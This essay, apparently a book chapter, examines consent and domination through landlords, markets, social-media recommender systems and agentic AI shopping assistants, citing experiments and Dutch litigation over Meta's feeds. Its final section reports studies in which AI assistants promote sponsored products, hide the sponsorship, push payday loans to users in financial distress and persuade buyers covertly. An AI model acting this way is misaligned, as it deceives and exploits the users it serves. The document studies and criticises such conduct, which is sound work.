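Carter and Kramer disagree with Pettit about cases where the powerful party is reliably kind. Suppose two landlords each have a clause that lets them change the terms later, and there is a 1% chance that the first will use it and a 40% chance that the second will. Carter and Kramer would say that the first landlord's tenant has lost much less freedom. Pettit replies that a slave is unfree because of his status, however unlikely his master is to interfere. But Pettit also says that domination varies with how much the powerful party would like to interfere, so the disagreement is smaller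 than it first appears.

Goldwater offers a third answer, that slavery always involves actual interference. The walls of a cell interfere with a prisoner who sits still all day, and a law interferes with people who never break it. This is convincing for walls and laws, because they would stop anyone who tried to get past them, but less so for a master who would let his slave do anything, unless the interference comes from the law of slavery rather than from the master.

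The probability of interference matters most to someone deciding whether to sign, and she would be sensible to prefer the kind landlord. But a low probability of interference doesn't give him a right to hold the power. If it depends only on his character, it may change when he sells the building. Carter and Kramer's account is better for measuring how much she stands to lose, and Pettit's is better for deciding whether the arrangement is legitimate.

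Pettit's definition requires that the powerful party be able to interfere with little difficulty or danger. Without that requirement, nobody could ever be free, since a few strangers could always join forces to rob someone. Strangers who risk prison don't meet it, but the landlord does because his own lease lets him interfere.

### Markets, competition and exit

Another objection is that the republican view implies that nearly everyone in a market dominates someone else. Gerald Gaus, whom Taylor quotes, called republicanism "profoundly antimarket" because a shopkeeper who could ruin a rival by cutting prices would apparently dominate him. *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019) also argues that markets are a major problem for anyone who thinks people are free only if no one could interfere with them arbitrarily.

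Taylor replies that competition takes away the power that republicans fear. An employer who pays less than the going wage loses workers to other firms, so he can't underpay them at will or without penalty. Adam Smith similarly observed that tradesmen were somewhat obliged to each of their hundred or thousand customers but not absolutely dependent on any of them. In a perfectly competitive market, nobody can set prices and anyone can leave without losing anything, so nobody has market power over anyone else.

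This is a good answer to Gaus, but it covers only markets that are reasonably close to the ideal. Taylor describes several that aren't. The Anaconda Copper Mining Company was almost the only employer in Butte, Montana, so its workers had few other places to work. Hospitals within a single city have colluded over nurses' pay, which they call "wage standardization". Workers may also be unable to afford to move, so Taylor suggests the state could help with relocation vouchers or an unconditional basic income. In a passage quoted in *Response to Eric MacGilvray's Review of The Well-Ordered Republic*, Frank Lovett, another republican, accepts that markets might be worth having even if they involve domination.

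Competition can also fail in less obvious ways. The tenant may have had fifty landlords to choose from before she signed, but moving costs now make it harder for her to leave, so her landlord faces less competition from the other forty-nine. If all fifty use the same clause, her next landlord would have the same power over her. Schmidt adds that a company losing customers often can't tell which of its practices drove them away, and may respond with more aggressive marketing. Customers also can't easily punish a company for a nudge they haven't noticed, and if the nudge increases sales, the market rewards it.

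When leaving is difficult, people need another way to object. Nien-hê Hsieh proposes that workers should have a right to contest decisions within their firms. Taylor accepts this for places like Butte but thinks it should be an exception, because unions and intrusive regulators can dominate people too. His view seems right for sushi, which a dissatisfied customer can easily buy elsewhere. It is less persuasive for a home or a long-held job, since much of what makes these valuable also makes them hard to leave.

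### Four signs of a controlled power

Anyone judging one party's power to change the terms can look for four safeguards. Each has a version that looks similar but leaves that party in control.

| Sign | What to look for | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She learns what will change, and why, early enough to act | A new version of the terms that doesn't show what is different |
| A usable exit | She can leave for somewhere with different terms, at a small cost compared with the change | A right to move out while still owing the remaining rent |
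| A right to contest | She can object and get a reasoned answer without putting her home at risk | A complaints address that nobody has to answer |
| A body able to overrule the option-setter | A tribunal or regulator can cancel the change, and he can't dismiss it | A panel that he appoints and can dissolve |

Notice is of little use on its own, because it only tells the tenant what is about to happen. Being able to leave easily can make up for a weak right to contest a change, as it does for the diner. But when leaving would be ruinous, the tenant needs a body that can overrule the landlord, since he could otherwise hear her objection and make the change anyway.

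Under the landlord's clause, the tenant gets only thirty days' notice. He could fix this by capping rent rises at inflation, letting her leave on a month's notice and agreeing to accept the rulings of a rent tribunal. If he is as kind as he seems, these changes would restrict him very little, and she could complain about the boiler without risking a steep rent rise.

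## Assessing a recommender system

The tenant's landlord had a handful of leases to arrange on a form. When she opens a social media app, the company behind it has millions of posts to choose from and can show her only one or two at a time. It chooses them with a recommender system, which is software that selects and ranks items for each user. When she taps on a video, the system records the tap as a sign that she wants more like it.

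### From ten million posts to one tap

Most large feeds work in roughly the following way, though the numbers here are only illustrative.

| Stage | What happens | Posts left |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | The company has everything it could show her tonight | 10,000,000 |
| Candidates | Quick filters pick posts from accounts she follows and posts that similar users liked | 500 |
| Ranking | A slower model scores the candidates and sorts them | 10 that she actually sees |
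| Tap | She opens one video | 1 |
| Retraining | The system updates its estimate of her tastes from the tap and from the nine posts she scrolled past | |

The first cut removes 99.995% of the posts. She could find many of them by searching, so they are formally still open to her. But she can't look for a post until she knows it exists, so in practice the posts she doesn't know about are hardly available to her.

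The company's own judgment shows most clearly in how it ranks posts. Suppose it scores each post by adding the chance that a user will like it to the chance that she will reply. A bread recipe with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.21. An argument about immigration, with chances of 8% and 6%, scores 0.14. If the company decides that a reply is worth five likes, the recipe scores 0.25 and the argument 0.38, so the argument now ranks first, although the predictions about her haven't changed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) says that platforms choose content largely by predicted views, clicks, watch time and other engagement.

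Her tap is weak evidence that she agrees to any of this. In Enoch's terms, she chose the video rather than the nine other posts she saw, but she did not choose it rather than the 490 lower-ranked candidates or the millions of posts that never became candidates. She may not have liked the video, either. Stray and colleagues cite a study in which Twitter users felt angry or sad when they read political tweets the platform recommended. Some people also use apps strategically to influence what they are shown. Interviewees in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) watched videos to the end to get more like them, and one stayed away from an app to "let the recommendation system cool down".

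Retraining the system on a user's taps makes the evidence of her preferences worse. Suppose she would tap on 30% of gardening posts and 20% of news posts, but each session shows her nine news posts and one gardening post. She will tap on an average of 1.8 news posts and 0.3 gardening posts per session, so a simple count suggests that she likes news six times as much. A better system divides her taps by the number of posts shown on each topic, but it still has very little data on gardening and may never detect her preference for it.

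### Susser's cafeteria

The philosopher Daniel Susser calls arrangements of this kind adaptive choice architectures. In *Invisible Influence* (2019), he asks what would happen if the owner of Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria could rearrange the food for each customer. This is common online, where a company can fit the arrangement to what it knows about a person's interests and weaknesses, and change it between visits.

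A recommender system's influence is hard to see. Susser borrows Martin Heidegger's observation that someone using a hammer pays attention to the nail and notices the hammer only when it fails. People using an app likewise pay attention to the posts rather than the app. One of his examples, from Calo and Rosenblat, is Uber, which used to show its drivers a coloured map of busy areas with the exact extra pay on offer. In October 2015 it removed the figures and kept the colours, so drivers who had learned to follow the map kept following it without knowing what they would earn.

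These features defeat the safeguards Schmidt relied on when he defended public nudges. Watchful citizens can spot a changed default and complain to others who face the same one, but even a watchful user sees only her own feed, which may be different tomorrow, and has nobody to compare it with. The company can easily compare users' feeds. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment in which Netflix changed how often it recommended certain categories to eight groups of about a million users each. The changes were similar in size to those in the company's routine tests.

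Susser infers that people are deeply open to manipulation, which he defines as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decisions. That definition is too broad, because it would cover a ranking that serves a user perfectly but that she has merely stopped thinking about. Nys and Engelen have a better test, which requires the manipulator to steer her towards the manipulator's own ends. But Susser's remedies don't depend on his definition. He wants designers to make some of their interventions visible even if the app becomes less smooth, companies to disclose the methods and aims of their systems, and anyone who manages this kind of influence to be held to a strict duty of care.

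### How changing a user's tastes can pay

So far the system has only predicted what the tenant likes. If its designers reward it for long-run engagement, it can also increase its reward by changing what she likes.

In another invented example, cooking videos keep a user in the app for 30 minutes a night. Political arguments keep her for only 20 minutes on the first night, but each night of them makes her a little more interested and adds a minute, up to a limit of 45. A system that maximises only the current night's minutes will always show her cooking, while one that maximises the total over 100 nights will show her arguments. The arguments keep her for less time than cooking on each of the first ten nights, but their total matches cooking's after 21 nights and reaches 4,175 minutes after 100, compared with 3,000 for cooking. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting her to become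 angrier about politics, as long as the system can discover that this sequence of videos keeps her in the app longer overall.

In 2022, Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to prevent this. They wanted recommender systems to estimate how their recommendations would change users, and to avoid undesirable changes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), which describes this approach, explains that such estimates need a model of how tastes change. Researchers can take one from psychology or learn one from data. Somebody also has to decide which changes are undesirable, which reopens the old argument about adaptive preferences.

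A later experiment tested part of the mechanism on a real platform. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video company that wanted people to use its app less at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the company boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed, but only for randomly chosen users. In the week of the campaign, late-night use among those users rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

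Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, as with the gardening posts. The reminders supplied the missing information, and the system then recommended more celebrity content. If they are right, the system detected a taste that users already had, so the experiment doesn't show a system profiting from changed tastes. It does show that a week of taps can alter what people see for weeks afterwards, in a direction the company didn't want.

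### Reordering posts changes feelings a little

Other experiments have measured how feeds affect people's opinions, and the early results were mostly null. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. The change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Stray and colleagues report that related experiments that cut reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no effect.

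A more targeted change did have an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the feeds of people using X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which picked out political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that after three days with unchanged feeds, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others for seven days, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

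| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Feeling towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 | 2.11 degrees warmer | 2.48 degrees colder |
| Plausible range | 0.15 to 4.06 warmer | 0.17 to 4.79 colder |

The effects are small and their ranges nearly reach zero, although the two experiments found effects in opposite directions, which support each other. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the final survey.

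In the final survey, 74.2% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which supports Susser's claim about visibility. They also kept all their options. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University. Participants could still reach demoted posts by scrolling far enough. But the median participant saw 94 posts a day, so moving a post far down the feed is not very different from removing it.

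### Switching the algorithm on and off

The Meta researchers found no political effect when they took the ranked feed away from people who were used to it, but they didn't test the effect of introducing one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switches in both directions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

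Each figure below compares people who had to switch with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Effect in percentage points | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Think the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Hold a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
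| Follow a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. It had no detectable effect on which party they supported or how much they disliked the other party.

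Switching the algorithm off therefore didn't reverse what switching it on did. The "off" comparison had 3,759 participants and the "on" comparison only 1,206, so a small sample can't explain this. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain it. The ranked feed showed more posts from political activists, and some users followed conservative activists and kept following them. They found that the chronological feeds of people who had spent the summer on the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

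A user who dislikes the ranking can turn it off, but the chronological feed she gets instead is filled partly by accounts she found through the ranking. The ranking's past selections have changed her fallback, much as past votes on public buildings changed the fallback in Barseghyan and Coate's model.

One reason for caution is that nobody in the experiment switched the algorithmic feed on and then off again, so the asymmetry comes from comparing two different groups. Those who began on the chronological feed were more educated and used X more. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but the groups may also have reacted differently for reasons nobody measured. The experiment also covered only one platform during one summer. Finally, users chose which accounts to follow, much as a woman might subscribe to a magazine she liked in a dentist's waiting room, and she would have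 no complaint against the dentist for putting it there.

A platform can tailor what it shows each user, and it could rank posts in other ways. Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Some moved up posts that were curious or compassionate, or that both parties' supporters would probably value, and another added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences. So a company can choose different aims for its ranking with little loss of engagement, which makes it harder to present the existing ranking as the only practical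 one.

### The companies' defence, and the use of controls

Some selection is unavoidable, since nobody can read ten million posts. Even a chronological feed isn't neutral. News organisations wrote about 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds Gauthier and colleagues studied and 11% of those in the ranked feeds, but the 27% reflects whom people had followed and how often those accounts posted.

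Companies can add that personalised selection is useful and that people who don't like it can leave. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment at the retailer Wayfair, in which customers who saw personalised recommendations searched more and were more likely to buy something than customers who saw a list of popular products. Several interviewees in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* left, at least for a while, when their feeds became repetitive.

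The best argument for the companies is that most people who could turn off the ranking don't. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) cites research on Twitter in 2022 that found between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues found a higher share on X in 2023, 24% of a sample of active users, but this is still a minority.

How much an unchanged setting proves about consent depends on why people left it alone. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of Instagram users hid their like counts when they had to ask for this, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. The other 65% turned the counts back on, so most people will use a control if they care about the result. But if the two groups were alike, about 34% accepted whichever setting they got.

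The same may not hold for feeds. If it does, the companies are right about most of their users but wrong about a large minority, who would have been just as silent under the opposite default. According to other Meta documents from 2022, young users rarely changed their settings and found it "overwhelming" to try.

### A legal right to another feed

The European Union's Digital Services Act is meant to give people a choice they can use. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, which roughly means one that isn't personalised (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025). Article 27 requires platforms with several versions to let users switch at any time through an easy-to-reach control, and Article 25 prohibits manipulative design.

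Checking that a control exists is easier than checking that people can use it. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), auditors from the accounting firm EY inspected Facebook and Instagram and concluded that the control for leaving the profiled feed was "directly and easily accessible". The Amsterdam District Court disagreed on 2 October 2025, in a case about the same two platforms brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) sets out the court's reasons. The control was hard to find in several parts of the apps, and users who did find it lost their choice when they moved to another section or reopened the app. The court held that Meta could not treat moving between sections as a decision to return to the profiled feed, and that making people choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue".

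The court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice of feed once she had made it, and to make the control easy to reach on the home pages and in the short-video sections. It didn't make the chronological feed the default for everyone. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

Such a right can be slow to take effect. Bits of Freedom had asked for urgent measures because of the Dutch election on 29 October. Meta argued that it needed six to twelve months, and the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so people voted under the old design. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, though about 4% of users didn't get them until mid-March.

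The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* on 10 March 2026. Meta had by then stopped contesting the breach in that appeal, but still planned to contest it in full proceedings. The court upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days. Meta then appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, and the case was still pending when Fabbri wrote in July.

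The orders apply only in the Netherlands. An undated DSA Observatory investigation also found that TikTok and Snapchat limited access to feeds without profiling. The European Commission, the main enforcer against the largest platforms, had not yet explained in detail what makes a control adequate. In August 2025, it was still looking for outside experts to find out how often people use such controls.

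The value of a right to one alternative also depends on how good that alternative is. Bits of Freedom complained that Meta's other feed came with a stripped-down interface, but the appeal judges didn't rule on this because the group had not made it part of its claim. The company that profits from the profiled feed designs both options, just as the landlord wrote all three leases.

### Letting users choose who ranks

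One way around this is to let somebody else do the ranking. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their feeds as they scroll according to 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. A service that people chose and paid for would have to compete for users. In the budget example, a second agenda setter helped the voter under the same condition.

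The field experiments show that outsiders can build such services without a platform's help, but with limits. Piccardi and colleagues' extension took about three seconds to load the first posts. Stray and colleagues could change feeds in desktop browsers but not in mobile apps. More seriously, their extension received only the top 30 to 50 posts that each platform had already selected, and had to find any others elsewhere. A rival ranker like this can reorder the ten posts on the tenant's screen but can't recover most of the posts the platform has already left out. The platform would have to give other companies access to its stock of posts to widen her options properly.

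### The seven questions applied to a feed

1. *What is she agreeing to?* With a tap, she agrees to watch one video. By using the app, she agrees to see a feed, which somebody has to select. She hasn't agreed in any informed way to what the company counts in the ranking, because she doesn't know what that is. Her consent to the use of her data is a separate matter.

2. *Who selected the options, and how much did that decide?* The company did, and it decided most of what she saw. X's ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological one. The effect on what people think is real but much smaller.

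3. *Is she worse off than the baseline?* A useful feed leaves her better off than no feed, and she can close the app without serious harm, so nobody is coercing her. But a European user has a right to a feed without profiling. When Facebook dropped her choice of that feed, it took away something she was entitled to, and the fact that she went on scrolling doesn't excuse it.

4. *Does the company take unfair advantage of her?* This is hard to show for someone who enjoys the app and uses it a little. The case is better against a company that learns its sleep reminders are keeping people awake and leaves the new recommendations in place, because it then profits from a weakness it has identified.

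5. *How far does the design steer her?* Meta's old design fails the reversal test, since refusing took repeated effort and accepting took none. The Dutch version is much better. Profiling is still the default, however, so Meta can infer little from the silence of someone who has never touched the control.

6. *Has the feed shaped what she wants?* Probably to some extent. That alone doesn't make her views less her own, particularly if she has read an account for weeks and found it persuasive. She would have a serious complaint if the system showed her posts because they would make her easier to hold, as in the example of the 100 nights. The experiments on X and on the short-video platform don't establish that.

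7. *Who controls the power to change the selection later?* The company can alter the ranking tonight without telling her, and Gauthier and colleagues warn that even researchers may not notice. She can leave, but she can't take the people she follows with her. Dutch users now control whether Meta profiles them for their feeds, because a court could overrule the company. For the rest of the ranking, neither they nor anyone else who uses a feed has that kind of control, and tapping on videos doesn't give the company a right to hold the power.

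## Assessing an AI assistant that searches, shortlists and acts

Suppose the tenant decides to move and asks an AI assistant to book a removal van for the last Saturday of the month for no more than £400. The assistant is *agentic*, meaning that it searches, shortlists and acts on a user's behalf. Unlike a feed, which at least leaves her several posts to choose from, the assistant may show her a single van and then pay for it.

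### One booking, from request to payment

The booking might go as follows, with invented numbers.

| Step | What the assistant does | What she authorised | What she never saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret | Takes "a removal van" to mean a van with two movers | The date and the £400 limit | Self-drive vans, which would have been cheaper |
| Search | Finds 60 firms on two booking sites | A search | Firms that neither site lists |
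| Discard | Drops 32 firms on date or price, and 20 rated below 4.5 stars | Dropping firms that miss her date or budget | The 4.5-star rule |
| Shortlist | Messages the other eight and keeps the first three to reply | Nothing in particular | Five later quotes, one of them for £300 |
| Recommend | Puts a £340 van first | Advice | Any commission the firm pays |
| Ask | Shows her the van, the price and an "approve" button | Paying this firm £340 | How the earlier steps went |
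| Act | Pays, and sends the firm her details | The payment and the details the job needs | The cancellation terms it accepted for her |

When she taps "approve", she permits the firm to charge her £340. She doesn't approve the process that selected the van, because she knows nothing about the star rule or the five unread quotes. In Enoch's terms, she agreed to this van rather than the other two on the shortlist, but she didn't agree to it rather than the £300 van.

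She could have approved the process too. If the assistant had told her at the start that it would consider only highly rated firms and stop after three quotes, and she had agreed, she could hardly complain about missing a cheaper van. She needs to know about any rule that could lead to a result she wouldn't have chosen, and about anyone who pays to influence the result. She doesn't need to know every step, just as Taylor's sushi diner doesn't need to watch the chef.

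*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. The tenant has formal authority over the booking, but the assistant and the company that provides it have most of the real authority.

The arithmetic of the town budgets applies here too. If searching for a van herself would take two hours and she values her time at £20 an hour, the £300 van would cost her £340 in all, so she has no reason to refuse anything the assistant offers for less than that. A provider that earns a commission on dearer vans can therefore have the assistant offer her one for almost £340, and she would still have reason to accept. Her approval is poor evidence that the assistant looked after her interests, though it is good evidence that using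 it beats searching alone.

### The first reply and the top row

Stopping at the first replies is a realistic fault. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which AI assistants bought restaurant meals and building work for imaginary customers. Other AI agents represented the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase counted as satisfactory only if it included everything the customer wanted, and its value to the customer was

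U = V × F − P,

where V is twice the average price of the items, F is 1 if everything fits and 0 if anything is missing, and P is the price paid. If a meal costs $20 on average, one for $18 that fits is worth 22. One for $15 at a restaurant without the live music she asked for is worth −15.

Every model was strongly biased towards the first proposal it received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4.1 showed the least bias in the market for building work, where it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Some models never waited to compare offers. A business could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by improving what it sold.

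Taking the first offer leaves a customer worse off only if another offer is better, and a further test suggests that this is often the case. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led the assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early offer from one of them. Most models also contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they could see, so an assistant that reports finding 100 firms may have compared very few.

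The order of the search results had little effect on the leading models in that market, but order had a large effect on a mock shop page. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models eight products in two rows of four and asked each to pick one for a typical person. They made 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, shuffling the positions and randomly varying prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels.

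They then fitted a model in which each product has a score, and the chance that the assistant picks it is proportional to *e* raised to that score. If a label adds β to the score of a product that had a chance *p*, the new chance is

*p*e^β / (1 − *p* + *p*e^β).

For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" has a β of 1.06, which raises a 10% chance to 24.3%.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
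|---|---|---|---|
| Chance with no label | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance with "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Chance with "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price rise that a move to the top row makes up for | About 100% | About 100% | About 17% |

Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced its effect, and the effect persisted when they received a plain ranked list instead of a web page. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row instead of the bottom one, a change that a user would have had no reason to notice.

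The shop decides which product gets the "Overall Pick" label and which goes in the top row. A user who thinks her assistant has judged the products for her may be getting the shop's recommendation. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six leading models were highly susceptible to nudges when they operated websites, and that more deliberation changed which nudges worked without removing the bias. Using an assistant therefore doesn't necessarily protect people from a badly designed page.

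These experiments show that such biases exist and vary between models, but they don't measure what shoppers get today, because developers have since replaced the models. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) also points out that most work of this kind sends questions written by researchers directly to the models, not through the apps that consumers use.

### When the provider has a favourite

The models in the shop were less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored", but models behave differently when the company running the assistant asks them to favour a sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with instructions that suggested, but didn't require, giving priority to certain airlines. The user then asked the assistant to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much.

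Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. In another test, the user had already chosen a non-sponsoring airline and asked the assistant to book it. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, often without saying it was sponsored (89% of the time for GPT-5.1 and 98% for Claude Opus 4.5).

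The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1% of the time on average) than to those who seemed poorer (48.6%). Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely in *Just Ask for a Table*, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Raising the company's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most seven percentage points, but raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. The two flights had comparable schedules, so the richer user paid more and got little or nothing for it, unlike a rich person whose friend suggests a nicer hotel.

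The most troubling result concerns users in financial distress. When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to promote payday lenders, both did so in all 100 trials with such a user. Ten other models did so in 95.8% of trials. The user may accept the loan voluntarily, and the assistant did not cause the distress. But a company that gives this instruction still takes advantage of a weak position it can identify from the conversation, which makes this a much clearer case of exploitation than an overpriced flight.

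### Advice that training has ruled out

A provider can narrow its assistant's advice even without a sponsor. Developers train models towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm, a process called alignment. Park calls the range of recommendations a model can still produce after alignment its "behavioural feasible set".

Park tested the models with 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either carry on and monitor it or halt production. Halting is the option that fits the developers' values. Park collected 50 answers from each model to a neutral version of each dilemma, and 50 more after each of three kinds of pressure: demands from shareholders, a threat of bankruptcy, and competition. A recommendation counted as reversed if the model favoured the safer option in the neutral version but chose it less than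 half the time under pressure.

Park measures how far a model has to depart from its usual behaviour to reach that point. If it normally picks the safer option with probability *p*, the minimum departure is

½ ln [1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))].

This is 0.51 when *p* is 90% and 1.61 when *p* is 99%, so a habit that looks only slightly stronger can be much harder to shift.

| Model | Recommendations reversed under pressure |
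|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after it | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 |

The comparison between the two versions of Llama is good evidence that training made the model less flexible, but not that the flexible version gave better advice. A threat of bankruptcy is a poor reason to keep selling food that is becoming contaminated, and a good human adviser wouldn't give way either. These were also small models advising managers, so we can infer little from the figures about booking a van.

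In a second test, more relevant to ordinary users, Park asked the two versions of Llama to rank the interests of five groups in decisions such as cutting costs. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8%. Afterwards the figures were 28% and 42%. The training changed whose interests the model favoured but did not make it neutral. A user who doesn't know this may mistake a provider's general policy for a judgment about her own case. The provider could publish the kinds of advice its assistant won't give, and the assistant could mention the policy when it applies.

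### What approval is worth

Asking the user to approve a purchase is the obvious safeguard against this. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well people protect themselves when they make the final choice. The researchers let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose one book to keep from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chat assistant. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The right-hand column below shows how accurately participants identified the sponsored books. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

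| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with the model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with the model told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

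Persuasion more than doubled the share of people who picked a sponsored book, while the order of the books made little difference. By the formula used for cookie banners, at least 56% of those who chose a sponsored book after persuasion would have chosen a different book with the neutral assistant. The share who picked a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels, but that difference could be due to chance.

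People were nonetheless content with what they got. Those who used a chat assistant rated the experience more highly than those who searched, but were no more confident that the book suited them. Everyone could swap the book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in each group that had faced persuasion. Roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their books changed their minds, so most of them still wanted the books.

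This somewhat supports the defenders of consent, because the persuaded readers weren't simply giving in to get rid of the assistant. But a reader can enjoy the conversation and find the book tolerable even if the process served somebody else. A provider can't tell from a high approval rating whether its assistant found what the user would have wanted most, because she never compares it with the options she didn't see.

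Frequent approval requests can take more time to check than they are worth. Suppose an assistant asks the tenant to approve 20 small steps a day, one in 200 of which would cost her £15 if she let it through. Checking each request for 30 seconds takes her ten minutes a day, and she catches one bad step every ten days on average. If her time is worth £20 an hour, she spends about £33 of it to save £15. She can sensibly stop reading the requests, but once she does, her approvals no longer show that she agreed to any particular step.

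A provider that designs such a system can't fairly blame her for approving the bad step. According to Wu and colleagues, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, has criticised repeated prompts that wear people down until they agree. An assistant should ask only before steps that are expensive or hard to undo, and do the rest under a standing permission with a spending limit. By giving that permission, she consents to a continuing power, so she should be able to see how the assistant has used it and withdraw it whenever she likes.

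### Advertising, commissions and the provider's own shop

Selling advertising is one of several ways a provider can earn money from its assistant's choices. According to NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), OpenAI announced in January that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free and $8-a-month plans, clearly labelled and separate from the answers. An audit cited in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT did show its advertisements below the response and apart from it. This is much less worrying than the instructions in Wu and colleagues' experiment, because the user can see where the advice ends.

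A provider can also take a commission on what people buy, or run its own shop. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) mentions an allegation that Apple changed its App Store ranking so that a search for music apps put Apple Music first and its rival Spotify 23rd. A provider that sells groceries or holidays would be similarly tempted to make its assistant favour its own products, and the user might never see the ranked list.

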